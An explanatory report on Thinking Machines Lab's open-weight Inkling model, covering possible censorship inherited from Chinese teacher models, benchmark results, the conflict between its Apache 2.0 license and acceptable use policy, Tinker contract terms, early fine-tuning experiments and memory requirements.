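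The worry has some basis. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, found that the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Cognition (2026), which makes AI coding tools, reported in July that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns. It said additional training had brought SWE-1.7, its newly released coding model built on K2.7, level with US models on this test. Cognition also tests whether models repeat propaganda or write less secure code for some clients than for others.

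Cognition also ran its propaganda and censorship test on Inkling. The lab, which had trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that may be censored, said the model showed "strong patterns of censorship non-compliance", meaning that it did not go along with censorship. The lab gave no score at the launch, so readers can't compare Inkling's result with those of SWE-1.7 or American models.

Other research suggests that censorship does not automatically pass from a teacher model to its student. The AI company CTGT trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refuses many questions about China or softens its answers. CTGT then tested both models on 152 pairs of similar prompts, one about China and one about something else, and found that the student did not inherit the censorship. When asked about the detention of Uyghurs, DeepSeek's model denied that there was evidence of camps,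 while the student described the evidence. But the training examples were about finance, and a commenter on CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* called the result self-evident for that reason.

Choosing a model with no Chinese teacher may not fully remove the influence of China's controlled information system. In a Nature paper, researchers identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public dataset used to train language models, and built a case study on China's media around political subjects (Fortune, 2026). The evidence suggests that this influence may extend beyond Chinese-built models, though it does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

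How much bias Inkling may have inherited depends largely on what the Kimi examples were about, which the lab has not described. Its model card mentions "synthetically generated" data without naming the models that generated it. The later reinforcement learning and anti-censorship training make a large inherited bias unlikely, and for a home insurer in Ohio the issue is mostly a matter of internal policy. A firm that writes about Chinese politics or markets should run its own tests in every language it plans to use, both before and after fine-tuning.

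### Results in July 2026

The lab published a long table of benchmark scores at the launch. This selection includes tests that Inkling did well on and tests that it lost badly:

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 29.7% | 26.6% | 35.9% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 82.2% |
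| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 56.4% | 71.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9% | 32.4% | 38.7% | 38.1% | 68.3% | 71.6% |
| IFBench | 79.8% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 72.7% |

Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields, and SWE-bench Verified uses real bugs in open-source software. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. The last two columns show results for closed models.

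Inkling beat Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest earlier American open-weight model, on every test here except IFBench. GLM-5.2 was clearly better at coding and hard reasoning, leading by almost 19 points on Terminal Bench. Inkling beat both Chinese models on factual accuracy and instruction following, which may matter more for office work than doing well on exam questions. Kimi K2.5 generated some of Inkling's first training examples, but Inkling still outscored it on Terminal Bench, 63.8% to 51.3%.

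Small differences between scores in the table mean little. The lab ran Inkling at an effort of 0.99, close to the maximum, so customers who choose a lower effort setting will get lower scores. For Terminal Bench, the lab ran Inkling with its own software but, where it could, used the scores other companies had reported for their models.

In July, Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. This was the highest score for an open-weight model from a US lab, ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra at 38 and gpt-oss-120b at 24. Artificial Analysis singled out Inkling's performance on GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks with chess-style ratings, where Inkling's 1238 was above Kimi K2.6's 1190. GLM-5.2 had 1514 on the same test. On the usual chess scale, that 276-point lead over Inkling means GLM-5.2's work would win about five out of six comparisons between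 the two.

The index score has since dropped sharply. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, a Portuguese-language page from August, lists Inkling at 25, and by November the score was 12. Artificial Analysis had switched to harder tests while the weights stayed the same, so the three scores are not comparable. But Inkling also fell relative to other models. In August it was above the median of 19 for open models of similar size, and in November it was well below the median of 23.

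### Why benchmarks do not measure adaptability

All these scores describe a model before a customer trains it. A customer cares about the score on its own task afterwards:

score after training = score before training + gain from training

Benchmarks give at best a rough idea of the first term and almost no information about the second. At Bridgewater, Qwen3-235B did far worse than GPT 5.5 before fine-tuning, so a firm choosing by those scores would have rejected the model that ended up ahead.

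The gain depends partly on how often the model already succeeds at the customer's task. Suppose the insurer uses reinforcement learning with four attempts per claim and a reward of 1 or 0. As explained earlier, a claim has no effect on training if all four attempts earn the same reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

A model that succeeds 30% of the time learns something from 75% of the claims, compared with 11% for a model that succeeds 3% of the time. Two models with the same result on Humanity's Last Exam could easily differ that much on insurance claims, because neither was trained on this insurer's definition of a flood.

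The gain also depends on properties the table doesn't cover, such as how much of a new skill fits into an adapter and how much the model forgets while learning it. If the developer has already trained a model heavily, its answers may vary too little for reinforcement learning to improve it much. Benchmarks are still useful for ruling models out. For example, a model that cannot understand speech at all is unlikely to learn how from a few thousand recorded calls.

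The lab's indirect evidence that Inkling learns quickly was mainly a chart of the model's average reward on reasoning tests kept out of training. According to Analytics Vidhya's *Complete Guide to Thinking Machines Inkling* (2026), the reward rose from 0.264 after the first supervised stage to 0.356 at release. The rise was log-linear, so each doubling of the number of attempts, such as from 7.5 million to 15 million or from 15 million to 30 million, added about the same amount.

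That is good evidence that the training was stable and had not plateaued, but poor evidence of rapid learning, because on a log-linear curve each further gain of the same size takes more attempts. The tests covered mathematics and science, where a program can check the answer, and few firms will ever run 30 million attempts.

Hugging Face provided the only outside example at the launch. It trained Inkling on Tinker with a method called ECHO, which suits models that work inside other software. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains only the model's own actions, such as the commands it types. ECHO also trains the model to predict what the software will send back, using the same error measure as pretraining, so the model learns from every step even without a score. The example shows that outsiders could train Inkling from the first day with a fairly new method. Hugging Face did not run the same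 training on another model, so the example provides little evidence about whether Inkling learns faster than its rivals.

A fair test would give several base models the same data and budget, search for the best learning rate for each, and compare their scores before and after training. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports part of such a test for a bug-finding model that Cognition trained with Applied Compute. It compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed bugs and false alarms. Training shrank the gap from 0.09 to 0 on data like the training data and from 0.49 to 0.29 on unfamiliar data, so the training carried over only partly.

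The insurer could run a small version of this test cheaply on Tinker by training Inkling, Kimi K2.6 and a smaller Qwen model on the same 20,000 claims, then comparing them on 2,000 claims held out from training. Most of the expense would be the handlers' time checking the labels, which the insurer would need to pay for whichever model it chose.

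## The license: Apache 2.0 and the acceptable use policy

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that allows almost any use. The lab also published an acceptable use policy with 30 restrictions, some of which prohibit automating decisions that lenders, employers and insurers might want to hand to the model.

### What Apache 2.0 allows

The Apache Software Foundation published the Apache License, Version 2.0, in 2004 for ordinary software. Section 2 gives every recipient a free, "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright license to copy, alter and distribute the work. A firm can therefore run Inkling for profit, fine-tune it, sell the result or host it for others without asking the lab. Section 3 also licenses any of the lab's patents that using the model would otherwise infringe. A firm loses that patent license if it sues anyone for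 patent infringement over Inkling.

The main conditions, in section 4, apply only to firms that distribute the weights. They must include a copy of the license, mark the files they changed and keep existing copyright and attribution notices. If the original came with a NOTICE file, they must include its attributions too. They don't have to publish their changes or their training data. The home insurer has none of these duties if it runs a fine-tuned Inkling on its own servers, because it isn't distributing the weights.

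A firm may also sell its fine-tuned model under stricter terms of its own. Section 4 expressly permits "additional or different license terms" for a modified work as a whole, provided the seller meets the license's other conditions. A Hugging Face user objected to this practice in a post about a fine-tuned version of an Apache-licensed Qwen model, but the post's title, *You cannot relicense an Apache 2.0 derivative under BSL 1.1*, overstates the restriction. (BSL 1.1, the Business Source License, limits commercial use.) Anyone can still get the original model under Apache 2.0.

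Sections 7 and 8 of Apache 2.0 exclude warranties and nearly all liability, so if a copyright holder sues a firm over Inkling's training data, the license gives the firm no right to recover its costs from the lab.

### The acceptable use policy

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), or Model AUP, dates from launch day, 15 July. Under its first paragraph, anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights agrees to the policy, unless the lab has agreed otherwise in writing. The policy also applies to "any modified version", so the lab evidently intends it to cover fine-tuned models.

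Many of the restrictions concern things that no ordinary firm would do, such as building weapons or running scams. The most important one for business, listed under "Hate, Harassment, and Discrimination", prohibits using the model to make "automated (non-human) decisions that affect an individual's rights", such as financial, legal, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social services decisions. The insurer would clearly break this rule if it let Inkling reject claims by itself. Using it to route claims to the right team is probably acceptable, because a person then decides whether to pay.

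A separate clause on professional services prohibits unlicensed medical, legal or financial advice and automating "consequential decisions in these domains without appropriate human oversight". The two clauses overlap, but the first has no exception for oversight. The most sensible reading is that the model may advise but a person must decide. This also fits the model card, in which Thinking Machines Lab recommends human review for high-stakes uses.

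Several other clauses could affect a fine-tuning project:

- A firm is responsible for its customers' use of the model as well as its own. If it sells a fine-tuned Inkling, it needs to put the restrictions in its own contracts.
- A firm must tell end users about any known material limitations or risks. It must also tell them that they are dealing with AI if the law requires this or if it would matter to them.
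- A firm may not infer employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Because Inkling accepts audio, this could rule out a tool that listens for anger in call-center workers' voices.
- A firm may not remove the model's safeguards in order to do something the policy prohibits. Training the model to stop refusing harmless questions about fraud would probably be fine.

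The lab can change the policy at any time, and a firm that keeps using the model accepts the changes. For material changes, the lab promises only "reasonable efforts" to notify users, such as posting a notice. A firm could spend months customizing the model and then find that the revised policy prohibits its use.

### A lender's credit model

Suppose a lender fine-tunes Inkling on 50,000 past loan applications and their outcomes to predict whether new applicants will repay. Whether this complies with the policy depends mostly on how the lender uses the predictions.

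| Use of the model | Likely position under the Model AUP |
|---|---|
| It approves and refuses personal loans by itself | Prohibited |
| It approves loans by itself, and a person reviews every refusal | Probably prohibited, because approvals are financial decisions too |
| It makes a recommendation, and a loan officer decides | Probably allowed, if the officer really considers each case |
| It reads income from payslips, and a separate formula decides | Unclear |
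| It approves and refuses loans to companies by itself | Probably prohibited without human oversight |

The lab lists financial decisions among its examples, so the lender has only a weak argument that nobody has a right to borrow and that refusing a loan therefore affects nobody's rights. In the payslip case, the lender has a better argument that the formula makes the decision and Inkling only reads a document. But if Inkling misreads an income of $5,200 as $2,500, its error decides the outcome. The rule on individuals' rights doesn't apply to company loans, but the rule on professional services probably does.

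Oversight could also become a formality. An officer who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably accept nearly all of them. The lab does not define "appropriate" oversight, but the lender would be in a stronger position if it gave officers time to read the file, let them overrule the model and recorded how often they did.

These limits are stricter than the law in many places. US lenders may automate credit decisions if they follow the rules on discrimination and explaining refusals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by machine, with exceptions, including one for explicit consent. The Model AUP has no such exceptions and applies to the listed uses "whether or not" they are illegal. A lender that wants full automation would therefore need the lab's written agreement or a different model.

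These limits would also apply if the lender sold its model to other banks. The lender would be responsible for those banks' compliance, even though it might have no way to see how long their loan officers spend on each application.

### Whether the policy binds people who download the weights

Within two days of the launch, a Hugging Face user complained on Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* page that the Apache 2.0 license and the acceptable use policy conflict. The user wrote that the policy applies to the weights and to fine-tuned versions, while the Apache label wrongly implies that the model is free and open-source software. The user asked the lab either to make the extra terms explicit, for example in a NOTICE file, or to drop the Apache license. The lab had not replied in the thread by 17 July.

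Including the acceptable use policy in a NOTICE file would draw attention to it, which could help the lab prove that users knew about it. But this would not make the policy part of the license, because under section 4 of the Apache license, the contents of a NOTICE file are for information only and do not modify the license. The lab would need a different license to make the policy part of its terms.

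The user also suggested that the policy might cover synthetic data made with Inkling. That seems unlikely, because the definition lists weights, parameters, "associated materials" and modified versions, but not the model's output. If a firm trained a small Qwen model on Inkling's answers, the policy would restrict how it used Inkling to generate them, but probably not how it later used the Qwen model.

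Another user, xlr8harder, published a copy of the weights on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 alone. According to the copy's page, the lab's version had no separate LICENSE or NOTICE file, so xlr8harder added the full Apache text. The page describes the acceptable use policy as a separate document and does not make it a condition of using the copy. It leaves open whether a particular downloader has made a separate agreement with the lab.

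The lab's best argument is that the Apache license gives permission under copyright and patent law, while the policy is a separate contract in which the user promises not to use that permission in certain ways. People can waive rights by contract, and nothing in the Apache license forbids a separate agreement. US courts have also enforced online terms against companies that knew about them and kept using the service anyway. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court enforced a website's terms against a company that collected data from the site every day and saw the terms each time. A lender whose lawyers have read the Model AUP would be in a similar position if it then downloaded the weights from the lab.

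However, a contract needs agreement, and someone can get Inkling without seeing the policy, for example by running the code on the lab's Hugging Face page that downloads the model automatically. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the same appeals court refused to hold people to terms that they could have seen only by scrolling past the download button. The lab's model card gives the license as "Apache 2.0" with no qualification, and Willison described Inkling the day after the launch simply as an Apache-licensed model. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published two weeks later, describes the lab's Inkling models as ones "that anyone can own, run, and customize". Courts usually interpret unclear terms against the party that wrote them.

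This argument is strongest for people who download the weights from the mirror. The lab grants the Apache license directly to each recipient, no matter how many times the weights have been copied, and a person who has never dealt with the lab has made no other agreement with it. A firm that already knows about the policy would gain much less by switching to the mirror, especially if it has previously downloaded the lab's own copy.

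It is also uncertain how much copyright protects the weights, because US copyright requires a human author and a training program sets a model's weights. If copyright does not protect them, people who use the mirror may not need the Apache license, and the lab would have to rely almost entirely on contracts.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) examined the policies of 30 AI developers and found that they make restrictions binding by putting them in a service's terms or the model's copyright license. Meta, for instance, put its policy in the license for Llama 2. A user who broke it would lose permission to use the model, and Meta could sue for copyright infringement. Thinking Machines Lab kept its policy outside the license, so it would probably have to sue for breach of contract and show what the breach had cost it, which would be hard for a model it gives away.

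The Model AUP itself contains no penalty, no right to inspect a firm's systems and no clause that ends the firm's right to use the model. Developers usually enforce such policies by limiting or closing a user's account, as Klyman explains, but that doesn't work against someone who holds the weights. The lab has more power over Tinker customers because it can suspend their accounts.

The Apache-only reading seems stronger for someone who took the weights without notice of the policy, and the lab's reading seems stronger for a company that knew about it. A regulated lender should follow the policy either way, because even if the lab never sued, the lender would have to explain a known breach to its auditors, insurers and any prospective buyer. Getting a written exception from the lab would be safer than relying on the Apache-only reading.

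The policy may exist partly because of the EU's AI Act. According to Klyman, the act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose the models' acceptable use policies, but not to enforce them.

### Which terms cover the later models

Thinking Machines Lab kept the same arrangement for later models. Its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), from 30 July, lists the license as Apache 2.0, and a version of the card on the reseller haimaker's *Inkling Small* page also links to an acceptable use page. In November, the lab planned to use Apache 2.0 again for Inkling 2 Small, whose weights it released after the hosted model.

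Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) announced another open-weight model on 20 November. The software directory TrustList and Unsloth's *Inkling-2-Mini-GGUF*, a converted copy for personal computers, both list the model under Apache 2.0. The July Model AUP names no particular model, so its wording also covers the new weights, and the same dispute applies to them.

### What Tinker's contract adds

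A firm that fine-tunes Inkling on Tinker also accepts Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026). The version of 10 January 2026 predates Inkling but covers the lab's own models. Where these terms conflict with the Model AUP over use of the weights, the Model AUP prevails. Large customers can negotiate an enterprise agreement that overrides the standard terms.

The customer keeps ownership of its training data, and the lab of the base model. The lab does not claim the "incremental changes" that fine-tuning makes to the model. With LoRA, those changes are the adapter. The lender would therefore own whatever rights exist in its adapter, but would still need permission to use Inkling with it.

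The right to export an adapter is less clear. Under the January terms, customers may not download the weights of the lab's own models unless the lab expressly agrees in writing. The lab has since published Inkling's weights, and it said that fine-tuned checkpoints of Inkling 2 Small would become downloadable when the base weights did. A firm that needs to be able to leave should get this right confirmed in its contract.

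In the contract, the lab promises not to train on customers' content, use it to improve the lab's technology in other ways, or share it with others for that purpose. However, an attached data-processing agreement lets the lab anonymize personal data and use the result "for its own purposes", which may conflict with that promise. A cautious customer could ask the lab to delete the anonymization clause.

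The most serious obstacle for the insurer and the lender is that the standard terms prohibit uploading legally protected data, including health information, financial information and other sensitive categories. Claims files often contain medical details, and loan applications consist largely of financial information. Both firms would need an enterprise agreement before sending these records to Tinker, or they would have to train the model elsewhere. Removing names might not be enough, because the ban covers types of information and mentions no exception for anonymized records.

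The terms also prohibit using Tinker to develop products that compete with the lab. Apache 2.0 has no such rule, so a software company that wants to sell its own AI model might have more freedom if it trained Inkling on other servers. Klyman found that several developers used such policies to keep competitors from using their models.

The customer carries most of the risk and must cover the lab's costs if someone sues over the customer's fine-tuning or data. The lab's liability is usually limited to $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is more. The insurer would spend less than $100 in its first year, so the lab's liability to it would be limited to $100. The limit does not apply to gross negligence, fraud or violations of the law, among other exceptions.

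Either side can end the contract at any time with written notice. The customer then normally has 30 days to export its data and any weights it is allowed to download, but the lab does not promise this to customers it removes for breaking the rules.

### Terms added by other hosts

The terms can differ when other companies distribute the same weights. Nvidia's download page for Inkling lists the Nvidia Open Model Agreement as the governing terms, with Apache 2.0 below them as "additional information". For the hosted trial version, Nvidia's documentation adds the company's API trial terms and lists the lab's acceptable use policy as a reference. A firm that downloads Inkling from Nvidia should read that agreement as well, or get the weights from Hugging Face instead. Use of Inkling-Small through the cloud company Vercel is subject to the lab's own terms and privacy policies.

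The terms differ most for free access. Thinking Machines Lab's *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026), dated 20 August, covers free use of the lab's models through outside platforms. The lab may keep prompts and answers permanently and train its models on them, the opposite of its promise on Tinker. Customer content does not count as confidential, and users may not submit personal, health or financial data. OpenRouter, which offers access to many companies' models, displays a similar warning for its free version of Inkling-Small and adds that the lab separates the logs from users' accounts before using them.

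An employee who wants to try the model quickly could easily paste a real claim into a free version. Before anyone starts testing, the insurer should tell staff which services they may use.

Users of the free terms also agree not to download or fine-tune any of the models those terms cover, even though the lab invites the public to do both with the open weights. The lab probably meant only that free access doesn't grant these rights, but a firm that plans to train Inkling has good reason to stick to a paid service.

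### How the terms compare with those of rival models

Inkling's terms are unusually restrictive for a model with an Apache label. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the model that Mantic trained, under Apache 2.0 in August 2025. It also came with a separate usage policy, but the policy's only request is that users obey the law. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B, Bridgewater's starting point, under Apache 2.0 without a policy like the Model AUP.

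Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT license. The MIT license is about as permissive as Apache 2.0 but has no express patent license. Moonshot's change applies only to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, which must display the model's name. A bank might dislike showing customers the name of a Chinese model, but the condition does not restrict which decisions the bank can use the model to make.

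A lender that wants to fully automate small personal loans, and has checked that the law allows it, would therefore be better off with Qwen or gpt-oss, because neither license would require a loan officer. The insurer has less reason to avoid Inkling, as long as its staff decide claims.

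## First reactions from practitioners

In the week of Inkling's release, two senior IBM technologists discussed it on *Mixture of Experts*, IBM's weekly AI podcast. Brodsky reports in *Inkling adds another name to open-weight AI* that Chris Hay had tried the model and called it "pretty good". Hay also liked its "interesting architectural choices" and said it was not the same as every other model. Aaron Baughman discussed the idea behind Inkling and suggested that the future of AI might lie less in building the biggest model than in letting people "customize, adapt and control" models for their own needs.

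Hay's quoted remarks don't mention any particular task. Baughman's argument is convenient for IBM, which has its own family of open models for businesses, Granite, although the podcast's standing disclaimer says that participants speak only for themselves. The argument also fits Granite better than Inkling, which is more than 30 times as large as the largest Granite 4.2 model. The Granite 4.2 models, which the podcast covered in September, have 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters.

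### Using the model as released

The lab had said that choosing a base model is partly a matter of feel, and a few reviewers published their impressions. As he usually does with new models, Willison asked Inkling to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as code. He then converted the drawing to an ordinary image and asked Inkling to describe it. The description was detailed but likened the bird to "a stork or seagull". It is hard to tell from this one test whether Inkling is bad at drawing pelicans or at recognizing them.

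Willison still found "a lot to like". He thought Inkling looked competitive with China's open-weight models, and he was glad to see another American rival to Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma 4.

A longer review, *What Thinking Machines’ Inkling Is Really Like, Part I*, examines the model's writing as an art critic might examine new work. The reviewer found that Inkling usually gives its conclusion first, adds a bridging phrase such as "To break this down further", divides the explanation into labeled sections and ends by offering to continue. It also tends to say exactly which part of an answer is uncertain. Its jokes were weaker than its answer when the reviewer asked for the most surprising thing it knew. Inkling explained that cells from a pregnancy can stay in the mother's body for decades, rather than giving the usual octopus facts.

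If the home insurer's software expects only a team name, Inkling's labeled sections and closing question will interfere. The reviewer saw Inkling's voice as a starting point that customers can change through Tinker, and promised fine-tuning experiments in a second part of the review. The first part is an early impression from a text-only platform, and the reviewer wrote some of it with Inkling's help.

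Design Arena, a site where people compare web apps without knowing which model built them, gathered judgments from many more users. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter that collected launch-day posts, reports that Inkling entered Design Arena's ranking for agent-built web apps in ninth place. It scored 1257, close to Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 and above every other American open-weight model. This is better than Inkling's middling coding benchmarks would suggest, but the ranking covers only one kind of work.

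### Reading the configuration and code

Raschka also found an extra normalization step in Inkling's configuration and code. Before the first layer, it rescales the numbers that represent each token. He wanted ablations of this step, the short convolutions and the position bias, as well as speed comparisons with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.2 under equal conditions. Without such tests, the architecture that Hay praised makes Inkling interesting to engineers but doesn't give a company a reason to choose it.

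Some of Inkling's speed depends on software that outsiders can improve. Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face replaced the lab's code for the convolutions with a faster version and gained 4% in tokens per second. According to Latent Space, replacing the attention code added another 11%, and neither change required retraining.

One commenter speculated that Inkling's unusual attention design would keep fine-tuning customers on Tinker, because code to compute gradients through it is hard to write well. But on launch day the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, announced support for reinforcement learning on Inkling, either with LoRA or by training all the weights, so firms with enough hardware already had an alternative to Tinker.

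### Comment on the announcement

Many other early reactions were about the lab's benchmark table and strategy. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, called Inkling the "new best American model" but placed it slightly behind GLM-5.2 on agent tasks and Kimi K2.6 on multimodal ones. The pseudonymous commentator Scaling01 was less impressed and considered it roughly equivalent to Kimi K2.6.

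One early poster praised Inkling as the only open-weight model that had not been distilled from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, that is, trained on their outputs. After others pointed to the training examples from Kimi K2.5, the poster conceded that the lab had distilled "only a tiny bit". Those examples don't show that the lab used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models directly, since neither company made Kimi K2.5, but they do mean that Inkling did not learn only from original data.

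*Thinky's Twinky Inkling* (2026), a newsletter article, argued that there was a "strong case" for choosing GLM-5.2 over Inkling to build a custom model for an internal workflow, because GLM-5.2 was considerably better at writing code before any fine-tuning. The article acknowledged that no benchmark yet measured how well a model responds to post-training. Inkling can process images, which GLM-5.2 cannot do as released. That advantage may not last, since Harry Partridge of Baseten had used further training to give GLM-5.2 some ability to process images.

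In *Why one should not write Thinking Machines off just yet*, Sukhareva (2026) called Inkling neither strong nor competitive, but thought the lab's approach could be a turning point in how companies build AI applications if Murati managed to carry it out. She acknowledged that she did not know whether this lab or another would succeed.

### The pretrained checkpoint and visible reasoning

On Inkling's Hugging Face page, one user complained about the license and another, Linksome, asked Thinking Machines Lab to release the pretrained checkpoint. A commenter on Product Hunt, a site for discussing new products, explained why some developers want a checkpoint that has not been through post-training. The commenter's team had used LoRA to train other open models for narrow jobs, such as extracting data from documents. The models kept "sliding back into the chatty assistant phrasing" they had learned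 in post-training, and the team spent much of its training time removing it.

It also lacks most of the useful behavior the lab added afterwards, including tool use and the control over thinking effort. A team that wants a model to work through a claims file will probably miss these, though a team extracting fields from invoices may not. The commenter's experience was with other models, so it doesn't show how hard Inkling's habits are to change.

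A second Hugging Face user, fractaldna22, objected to Inkling's chain of thought, the visible text in which it works through a problem before answering. The complaint, in a thread titled "Chain-of-thought dependence is destroying direct conversational convergence", seems to be that Inkling reasons when the user just wants a conversation. Lowering the thinking effort should help, and other early users found the reasoning "sharp and concise". A firm that needs fast replies, for example on a phone line, should still test the model at low effort before training it.

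Neither thread had a reply from the lab about half a day after it opened.

### What the lab disclosed about its training data

Several commenters praised the launch post for its technical detail, while Willison complained about how little the lab said about data. Both judgments are fair. The launch post explains the architecture and training methods at length. The document Willison criticized, Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation*, is a short note on the lab's general practices and is "not specific to any single model". According to the note, the lab began collecting data in 2025, and the datasets contain trillions of tokens and may include personal information. An insurer could learn very little from it about whether Inkling was trained on reliable insurance documents.

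The AI Accountability Lab (2026), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, assessed the longer summary that Inkling's developer wrote for the European market. On 20 July, the group gave the summary 67.23% for transparency and 70.77% for usefulness, a C+ on both.

The group compared the summary with the official template and scored each part on up to six measures. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count toward transparency, while accessibility and ease of understanding count toward usefulness.

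| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Document as a whole | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| General information | 72.1% | 100% |
| Public datasets | 54.2% | 100% |
| Private datasets | 89.1% | 100% |
| Data collected from websites | 56.5% | 39.8% |
| User data | 100% | Not scored |
| Synthetic and other data | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Data processing | 100% | 78.6% |
| **Total** | **67.2%** | **70.8%** |

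The transparency total is well below 77.8%, the simple average of its eight parts, so the lower-scoring parts evidently carry more weight.

The summary lost points mainly because the lab gave general information where the template encourages detail. The website data section scored zero for accessibility, and the synthetic data section scored zero for ease of understanding. The synthetic data score matters to firms that want to know what role Kimi K2.5 played. The group also rated the severity of each problem, from minor issues the lab could easily fix to missing information that would require major changes. It rated the accuracy of the website data section among the most severe problems.

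These scores measure how well the lab filled in a form, so a firm can't tell from a C+ whether the data was good or lawfully obtained. The lab got a perfect score for user data because it answered that section properly, which doesn't mean anyone checked the answer.

### Early tests of fine-tuning

Willison, Raschka and the longer review all assessed Inkling as the lab released it, and Hay didn't mention training it. Very few people published results from fine-tuning Inkling in July or August, even though customization was the lab's main argument for the model. Apart from Hugging Face's example at the launch, the most informative early attempt was a small one involving poker.

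*inkling-calibration* (2026), a GitHub project, used Tinker to train Inkling to estimate a player's chance of winning a two-player poker hand after the first three shared cards. A separate program calculated the true chance, and the reward was based on the Brier score. Before training, Inkling already did much better than two simple methods, one of which always gave the same estimate, but its estimates were too close to 50%. For weak hands they were 12 to 15 percentage points too high, so a hand with a 20% chance of winning would get an estimate of about 33%.

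Fine-tuning did not correct this error. The developer tried again with a more even mix of weak and strong hands, and the estimates for weak hands were just as bad or slightly worse.

The pilot was too small to be strong evidence against Inkling. Each run made only three to five updates to the weights, at a learning rate of 0.000005. *Allspark* (2026), a September study that used reinforcement learning on the smaller Inkling-Small, ran for 72 steps at learning rates four to ten times as high. The poker result is more useful as a warning about calibration, because it suggests that a model can forecast world events well and still estimate other probabilities badly. Thinking Machines Lab had reported that a slightly different version of Inkling tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.1 on ForecastBench, a test of predicting real events, when neither model could search the web.

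The fullest outside test came on 2 September. In Bespoke Labs' *Personalizing Inkling for your Code Repository with Post-Training*, Patel, Dimakis and Sathiamoorthy trained Inkling to fix bugs in fontTools, a Python library for working with fonts. Each task described one of two bugs, and the model had to find the other and fix both. The team first used 146 successful solutions from Claude Opus 4.8 for supervised fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning on 92 new tasks with a reward that also encouraged efficient work.

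The team tested Inkling on 10 new fontTools tasks and 10 tasks from SQLGlot, a library that was not part of this training, with 10 attempts per task. The team also ran two general coding benchmarks.

| Test | Inkling | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| fontTools | 0% | 52% | 57% |
| SQLGlot | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 38.4% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 53.6% | 53.1% | 56.7% |

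The supervised stage clearly worked. The further 5-point gain from reinforcement learning is less certain, because chance can easily move a pass rate near 50% by that much over 100 attempts. The training didn't noticeably damage general coding ability, and the final model used 45% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench and 35% fewer on SWE-bench Lite.

Inkling improved almost as much on SQLGlot as on fontTools, so it probably learned little that was specific to fontTools. Bespoke Labs suggests that the model may have picked up general repair skills, or just become good at this type of artificial task. In its records, the original Inkling almost never ran a project's full set of tests, while the final version ran it about 2.5 times per attempt on fontTools and 4 times on SQLGlot. This may help explain the improvement, because running every test is a good way to find a bug that nobody has mentioned.

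A firm could try to get the same behavior with one sentence in the prompt, such as "Run the full test suite and fix anything that fails." Bespoke Labs, which sells training data and environments, reported results only for an ordinary request to fix the bug. It also did not report how often Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger model that supplied the training examples, solved the 10 fontTools test tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a firm can improve Inkling considerably with a small set of good examples, but not that the fine-tuned model outperforms Claude Opus 4.8 or the original Inkling with a better prompt.

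Researchers also began to use Inkling that month. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), they fine-tuned it to predict whether training a model on a given dataset would produce a particular behavior. One version learned from written reasoning as well as answers. The behavior appeared in only 12% of its training examples, compared with a natural rate of about 25%, and the researchers warned that this would make the model predict the behavior too rarely. The insurer's model could likewise predict fraud too rarely if the insurer trained it on the best-explained claims and most of those were honest.

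## Hardware, prices and the smaller Inkling-Small

Inkling's weights are free, but running the model takes at least four of Nvidia's large data-center chips. For the volume of text most firms process, paying Thinking Machines Lab or another host by the token costs much less.

### Memory and chips

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The lab distributes Inkling in two formats. BF16 uses 16 bits, or 2 bytes, for each weight:

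975 billion × 2 bytes = 1,950 GB, or 1.95 TB

NVFP4 uses 4 bits for each weight, plus an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit each:

975 billion × 4.5 bits ÷ 8 = 548 GB

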